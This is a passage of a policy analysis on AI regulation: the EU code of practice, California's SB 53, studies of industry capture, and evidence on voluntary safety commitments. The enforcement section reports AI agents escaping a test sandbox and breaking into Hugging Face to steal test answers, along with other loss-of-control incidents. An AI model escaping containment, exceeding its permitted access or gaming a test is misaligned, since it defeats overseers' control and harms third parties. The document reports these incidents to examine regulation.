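Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, tests its models against it and continues only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. These steps are similar to the Seoul commitments, and the main additions are deadlines, outside evaluation in most cases, and a report on each model for the AI Office. The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.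 OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked abilities three months earlier, so the code is stricter than the company's framework in this respect.

### Who shaped the European code

The AI Office appointed 13 experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting groups. More than 1,000 people and organisations could comment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

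Large developers had other ways to influence the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The report's main complaint, as summarised in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), was that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

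The most contested change came in the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination, along with other risks to fundamental rights, from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code again requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but does not include these rights among the four named risks. When enforcement began, the Commission mentioned threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

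The drafters defended the process as open. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited written feedback from everyone in the working groups and pointed readers to a public website explaining the text. This describes the formal procedure fairly, but the campaigners complained mostly about access outside it. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

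Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is easier to apply here than in Japan, because the code is based on a statute. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the third draft moved away from a public interest that legislators had written down. The companies' lobbying is also on record. But the final text restored part of what the third draft had removed and kept external evaluation and incident reports, so any capture of the code by companies was partial.

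### Who signed

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported that, a day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text. Meta then refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

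Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalties, but it was unwilling to follow a text that a regulator could use to judge it.

### California's two bills

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from OpenAI and others, then asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it.

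Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the Act's findings, the legislature described publishing a framework as an industry best practice that not all developers followed adequately. The central clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only internally. The company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

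The bill became weaker during its passage. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version in which developers would have undergone annual audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The final Act has no audits. The California Legislature's list of late changes also includes these:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
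- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models for internal use, and would send confidential summaries to the state instead.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill and asked the state to treat developers that had signed the EU code as already compliant. Anthropic supported the bill. The cuts favoured the industry, but Wiener had lost a stricter bill the year before and needed one that Newsom would sign, which is enough to explain at least some of the cuts.

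### What the two legal texts added

| Subject | Company frameworks | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them, covering four named risks and any others it identifies | The company sets them for catastrophic risks |
| Who can read the framework | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, apart from redactions |
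| Incident reports | No general duty | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Up to the company | Signatories should not retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies | Legal protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside evaluation | Up to the company | Required, with exceptions | The company describes its approach |
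| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California requires companies to disclose to the public, while the EU requires them to disclose mainly to regulators. Californians can therefore compare a company's conduct with its published promises. European officials can demand much more information, but outsiders have to trust them to use it.

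The final European code is somewhat weaker on whistleblowers than the third draft, which had a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report risks. The final code instead mentions non-retaliation among the signs of a healthy company culture, though the AI Office runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

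### The first test of enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI was one of the companies that had promised to guard against such a loss of control, and it was subject to a law written for those companies.

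A senior official in the governor's emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Act covers deaths, injuries and certain dangerous deceptions by a model outside a test, and nobody was hurt. The late change that limited some categories to actual harm may be part of the reason the attack was not covered. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act.

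Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own bill, but its audits would at least have given the state a source of information that OpenAI did not control. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed to limit their inquiry to 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. He also claims that the company's safety promises were deceptive, so an ordinary consumer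 law may help enforce them. He is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

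On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, the rules become enforceable only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

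Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Japanese officials had the same difficulty under the AI Promotion Act, but the Commission can fine a company that withholds information.

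Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. The Commission had not announced a fine by early December.

### When companies rewrite their promises

A law that holds a company to its own framework is only as strict as the framework. The first dispute over this came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own against the company's wishes, because OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards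 only for models that can also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If a court accepted that argument, a developer could benefit from writing a vague framework.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a statement to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, shortly before launching a model that needed stronger protection, Anthropic decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. In February 2026 it withdrew its firmest commitment, a 2023 promise to pause training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind, reasoning that a pause by one careful company would not help if others carried on. It promised regular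 risk reports and a public safety plan instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its February change, and did not prevent it. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not need state approval. Publication may deter some changes, since customers, staff and journalists can see them.

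In August 2026, a year after lobbying against the Californian bill, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would struggle with the cost. That would be the older kind of capture that Stigler described. If the $500 million revenue threshold stays, the smallest developers would escape most of the burden.

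The EU has a stronger defence against companies weakening their frameworks. A signatory must send its updated framework to the AI Office, where officials can find it inadequate under the AI Act even if the company has fully complied with it. They have not yet publicly rejected one.

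## Evidence that industry captures AI policy

Companies asked governments for many changes to AI rules and codes, and they got some of them. Several research teams have looked for a wider pattern, mainly in the United States and Europe. They have found plenty of evidence about the methods companies use, but much less about how far those methods change the rules.

### What experts see and what journalists report

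Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts, mostly in the United States, included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

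| Method | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research on AI |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping the contents of training data secret |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics who have never built an AI system |
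| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Despite these numbers, most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried that companies might end up with weak rules or none. Companies using AI rules against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described, came up in only three interviews. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

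Interviews show what people have seen or suspect. The researchers did not choose their experts at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The experts also disagreed about what AI regulation is for, naming 14 goals between them. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes capture hard to diagnose, because anyone who alleges it first has to say what the public interest is.

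In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection of articles that researchers had chosen because they dealt with capture.

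Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection of articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Reuters may seldom report lobbying, or the researchers may have looked for articles about it.

The articles were also difficult to code. Two members of the team read each one separately, and at first they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any instance on which they could not agree. The procedure is reasonable, but another team could easily arrive at a different total.

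The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It includes exaggerating what AI can do, sponsoring events and ignoring existing law. A developer that copies books without permission may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that journalists regularly report companies using a wide range of tactics, often two or three in the same story.

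### Influence before the first draft

Agenda-setting affects which rules officials consider. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Anthropic's 2023 safety framework and the White House commitments, which companies could offer as ready-made approaches to regulation. Companies also steer discussions towards technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

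Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work itself could have this effect. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce what the law costs a company. Sometimes it does so by avoiding a rule. For example, a messaging company that encrypts messages so that even its own staff cannot read them has nothing to hand over when the police ask. Yew and Judge argue that safety testing can also influence which rules governments adopt, roughly as follows:

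1. A developer presents its tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, and promises to add safeguards at that point.
2. It also tells legislators that the science of testing is young, so they should not write detailed laws yet.
3. Governments, universities and industry funds pay for more research on testing.
4. The research makes the voluntary promises look more credible, and the case for a law seems less urgent.

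Some AI developers make voluntary commitments based on science that they consider too immature to support a law. In a 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

This argument rests on examples, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are useless. The science of testing was young in 2024, so Amodei's point could be both correct and convenient for Anthropic. Later events fit the theory only in part. The EU and California wrote company frameworks into law, so voluntary frameworks did not prevent regulation there. They did influence its form, since the companies still set most of their own thresholds.

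Yew and Judge's other example is open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Google asked the EU to leave it out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation. The final Act exempts much of it, as Google asked, but universities and volunteer programmers also benefit, so the exemption does not show that the public lost.

### Lobbying and public comments

Industry has far more access to officials than other groups do. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, it employed 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. Some companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

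Companies also hire people who know government officials. Birhane and colleagues found ten reported cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The French case was probably Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs. He joined the developer Mistral AI and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company.

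Public consultations are more open, but companies might still dominate them by supplying more technical material than others can produce or officials can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of this in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. It excludes comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and analyses the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

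In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and public bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Commenters of every kind cited their own work, but 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 companies, accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

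Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But citations are only one way to persuade an official. JEITA and Keidanren changed a passage in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business by suggesting a replacement sentence, which a count of citations would miss. Companies may also have no published source to cite for their most valuable information, such as how their unreleased models fail in testing.

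The study could not show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the consultations have not yet led to one. Other research suggests that an official reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without a change to the binding text. Influence on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business is easier to assess because the ministries specified in their replies which requests led to changes.

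### The capture test and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

These four studies focus on the United States and Europe, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture may take a very different form elsewhere. For Japan and the G7, the best evidence is the official record of drafts, comments and committee members. The table applies Carpenter and Moss's three-part test to that record.

| Condition | AI Guidelines for Business | G7 code of conduct |
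|---|---|---|
| Stated public interest | Met for single provisions, though open to dispute | Met for training data |
| Shift towards industry | Met on some provisions, not for the text as a whole | Met for training data |
| Industry action that caused it | Met on those provisions | Cannot be judged |

The most serious possible case of industry capture in the Japanese guidelines is that the ministries, at industry's request, softened the draft's plain duty to tell people when AI output had influenced a business decision.

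Read literally, the draft might have required firms to notify people about trivial uses, such as software that sorts customers' emails, so loosening the duty did not necessarily harm the public. But if the aim is to inform people about decisions that matter to them, such as a rejected job application, the ministries could have kept the duty for those decisions and dropped it for the rest. Instead they loosened it for all of them. The final guidelines still ask employers to tell applicants when software has informed a decision, so this is weak capture at most.

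The text as a whole does not pass the test, because the ministries rejected several of industry's larger requests.

The test cannot settle whether companies persuaded officials to make the guidelines voluntary. Carpenter and Moss look for a shift, and Japan had no binding AI law to move away from in 2024. If company staff had convinced the ministries before anyone wrote a draft, the published comments would not show it. Yet 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to influence at this early stage. Working papers from before December 2023, or interviews with the officials and panel members, would be better evidence than the consultation. Japan's history of administrative guidance is another possible explanation, since its ministries preferred persuasion to orders long before AI companies could gain from it.

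### The capture test and the G7 code

Analysts can judge the G7 code against the governments' own stated concerns rather than treating the October draft as the public interest. In the OECD's questionnaire of summer 2023, the governments named privacy and intellectual property among their main worries, which is a usable statement of what they wanted to protect and specific enough to argue about. The final code moved away from these concerns when the G7 weakened the draft's safeguards for training data, so the first two conditions are met for privacy and intellectual property.

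Nobody can yet judge the third, because the American delegation wanted the White House wording regardless of SIIA's letter. The texts that negotiators exchanged between 9 and 30 October, with each government's comments, would show which government proposed the change. Researchers would still have to find out whether companies had asked that government for it.

The passages copied from the White House commitments also do not meet the test by themselves, because they do not show that the G7 abandoned anything stricter. The G7's decision to leave out the compliance checks that the EU wanted is more suspicious, but the public record does not show whether companies were behind the American opposition to them.

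Whether companies captured the G7 process depends on how a writer defines capture. Wei and colleagues count influence through shared assumptions and social status, so an analyst using their definition would not need to prove that companies acted deliberately, but would still need to show that industry influence caused a harmful change. That evidence is missing for the G7 code. Birhane and colleagues' list includes "government adopting industry framing", and an official text that repeats commitments based on company practice might qualify without proof that industry influence caused it.

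### Binding regulators can be captured too

Ball disputes a common assumption among critics of voluntary rules, that a regulator with legal powers would resist industry better. He draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people who respond to their own incentives. A central AI regulator would depend on developers for technical knowledge and meet them constantly, so its staff could come to share the developers' outlook even without corruption.

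Ball also expects pressure from other industries. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and a single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for protection. He cites a Nevada bill that would make licensed professionals review AI output that competes with their work. Newspapers and record companies that wanted to sell licences put similar pressure on Japan's training data code, even though it was voluntary.

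The competing certifiers in Ball's scheme partly address the risk of capture, since winning over one of them would not give anyone control of the rules. But certifiers need developers as customers. Yew and Judge compare outside evaluators of AI to the credit rating agencies that earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. Companies could also lobby the officials who supervise the certifiers.

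Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most AI-specific rules. He argues that legislatures writing law for a new technology tend to serve the best-organised interests, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to influence the rules meant to restrain them. He considers general laws on contracts, fraud and compensation for harm safer because they apply to everybody and change slowly. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on older general laws, gives his view some support.

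But general law also has weaknesses. Courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which is inadequate for a model that could help make a biological weapon. Judges applying general law can also defer to industry, as Edelman found in American discrimination cases.

The possibility of capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, with outside participation and published records, more than a reason not to have one. Voluntary rules may also seem freer of industry influence than they are, because companies have little need to capture rules they can ignore. Developers fought hard over the EU's code of practice, which officials could use to judge them. The evidence of capture in Japan may be weak partly because the guidelines could do companies little harm.

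### Companies that ask for regulation

Some companies lobby for rules, which seems to contradict the idea that industry captures policy by keeping it weak. Anthropic supported binding rules in California and Japan, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave several explanations for such support. Some companies may sincerely want to protect the public. Others want predictable rules or a chance to embarrass a competitor with a bad reputation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies liked to turn their existing practices into law because it would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Ball is more doubtful about this last motive, noting that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against new competitors in recent decades.

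A company's public support for regulation in general is weak evidence for or against capture. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models and asked for basic documentation and review. Comparing a company's proposal with its existing practice is more useful. Anthropic asked Japan to require a risk report every six months, after promising to publish regular risk reports of its own. The proposal would have bound competitors that publish less and given the public more information. A company can gain from a good rule, so its motive does not settle whether a government should adopt the rule.

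### Governments that want light rules for their own reasons

A government may also relax its rules without being lobbied. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief, common among policymakers since 2022, that a country must remove safety rules or lose an AI race to China or the United States. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is mistaken because national security requires stronger rules. If he is right, officials who act on it harm the public, but this is not capture if they reached the decision on their own.

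A government may also weaken AI rules because it wants economic growth. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that weaker regulation does not guarantee innovation. It cited the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the success of American technology companies to other factors, including Europe's fragmented market and differences in access to capital. The Commission could have been wrong about growth without having been captured by industry.

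But officials may have learned these beliefs from companies. According to Wei and colleagues, companies regularly tell American policymakers that regulation would hand an "AI arms race" to China. Birhane and colleagues found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the 100 articles they analyzed, and arguments about competitiveness in 12. Eight articles included both the competitiveness argument and a government repeating an industry position. This overlap doesn't show who persuaded whom, and officials worried about growth might well say the same things without hearing them from a company.

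In Japan, the timing gives some support to the government's own account. The Social Principles already listed innovation in 2019, and MIC was already worried that public anxiety would slow the use of AI, years before OpenAI's chief executive visited the prime minister. But large Japanese companies were close to the ministries throughout and also wanted growth, so nobody can separate the two influences completely. The penalties outlined in November 2026 show that wanting growth did not commit the government to voluntary rules for every company.

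## Evidence on whether voluntary commitments change company behaviour

Supporters of voluntary AI rules say that governments can issue them faster than laws and use them to learn more from companies, reach more firms and change how firms work. They are right about speed, as the G7's quick progress from summit to code showed. Wider adoption is harder to confirm, because Japan's ministries publish no figure for how many firms use their guidelines, and few organisations report to the OECD.

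Voluntary rules on AI multiplied quickly even before ChatGPT. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University searched worldwide for soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019 and found 634. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* summarises their results. About 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 or later, and governments had created more than a third. Only about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any way of implementing or enforcing the rules.

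Even that figure is high, because it uses a broad definition of mechanisms. *Soft law 2.0*, a longer account of the same database, counts staff training, a budget or an internal "champion" as mechanisms, as well as checks by outsiders. Only 16 of the 634 programmes were certification schemes or similar arrangements. The count is based on what the documents contained, so it cannot show whether companies followed them.

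### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the White House's own wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

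The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores on individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
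| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the White House listed | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

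The highest-scoring promises are easy for companies to keep. Companies want customers to know what their models can do, and every signatory earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

Watermarking and other ways of marking AI content had the highest average score of the eight commitments, 92 per cent. Many companies got a full score because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, higher than the signatories' average on any other commitment.

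The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies develop few models, and a careful company might prefer not to describe its security. Eight companies also scored zero on the promise to reward people who report flaws. Secrecy is hard to justify there, because outsiders can respond only to a reward they know about.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, but the companies had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reports. Some companies with low scores may therefore have good practices that they did not disclose. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its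 platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed company behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were a better fit for what it already did. That is plausible for OpenAI, whose earlier testing of GPT-4 matched the White House's red-teaming list.

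The best evidence of change concerns companies' cooperation with government and each other. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models, and the institute did not exist when they made their commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month as they made their commitments. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Its six members, which include Amazon and Meta, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other signatories. But they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and write it up.

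### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a better test because anyone can check whether a company has published the safety framework it promised. Three developers had one before the commitments, and twelve did by late 2025. This is the clearest gain from any voluntary AI commitment, although by 2025 the EU's code of practice and California's bill were also pushing companies to adopt such frameworks.

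Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

Most of the published frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is severe for a young industry. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, so companies could improve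 considerably by adopting practices already in use.

Much of the problem is the wording of the frameworks. Most companies say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". If such a company found a dangerous ability in its model and carried on, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken its promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

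### Grades and retreats in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. OpenAI's grade had fallen since the previous edition, while Meta's rose from D to D+ after it published a fuller framework. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. Mistral came last despite having signed the EU's code of practice, but the EU could not enforce its rules until August, so the grade is weak evidence about whether binding rules work.

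There is reason for some caution about the grades. Companies earn credit on two indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. Each of the seven experts chose how much weight to give the indicators, and one of them runs Encode, a group that sponsored California's SB 53. The institute also campaigns on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

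The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, a finding that depends much less on the experts' opinions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, offers competition as an explanation for these changes. A company that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals, and once one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

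This pressure gives companies more reason to abandon a pledge to pause than to abandon watermarks or published test reports, which cost them much less.

### The staff who have to keep the promises

The scores provide little information about what happens inside a company between making a commitment and releasing a product. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed AI ethics staff at eight American technology companies between February and July 2023, so their findings reflect conditions around the time of the White House commitments.

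Some staff made ethics work routine by requiring fixed steps before a product's release or making documentation compulsory. Others did so by building tools that many teams could reuse. The ethics team at one social media company had no data on users' race or sex, so it devised a measure of how unequal users' experiences were overall and worked to reduce that inequality.

The interviewees could not make product teams cooperate. They spent much of their time looking for colleagues who would let them examine a product, often people with a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," one of them said. They also struggled to win support for work on harms that had not yet happened. Five of the 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers.

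Later research suggests that responsible AI work has become more common but has the same weaknesses. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, finds that staff have become more aware of the risks, the work is more professional, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But many staff still lack training and management support, and the tools often do not suit the particular product. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but not fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

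Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are good evidence of what staff do and find difficult but poor evidence of whether products became safer. They also provide little information about Japan, since 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.

### Chemical plants and Responsible Care

Researchers can measure results more directly in older industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

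The programme resembled today's AI codes. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but each company set its own targets. Companies had to reduce their waste, for example, but chose by how much. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider checked. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

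King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, an article published in 2000, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their method had four steps:

1. They took the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government each year, for 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996.
2. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
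3. For each plant, they estimated the emissions they would expect from its size and its branch of the industry that year, and compared the estimate with the actual figure. A plant above its estimate was dirtier than similar plants.
4. They combined the plants into company scores and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. The researchers were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped its members improve.

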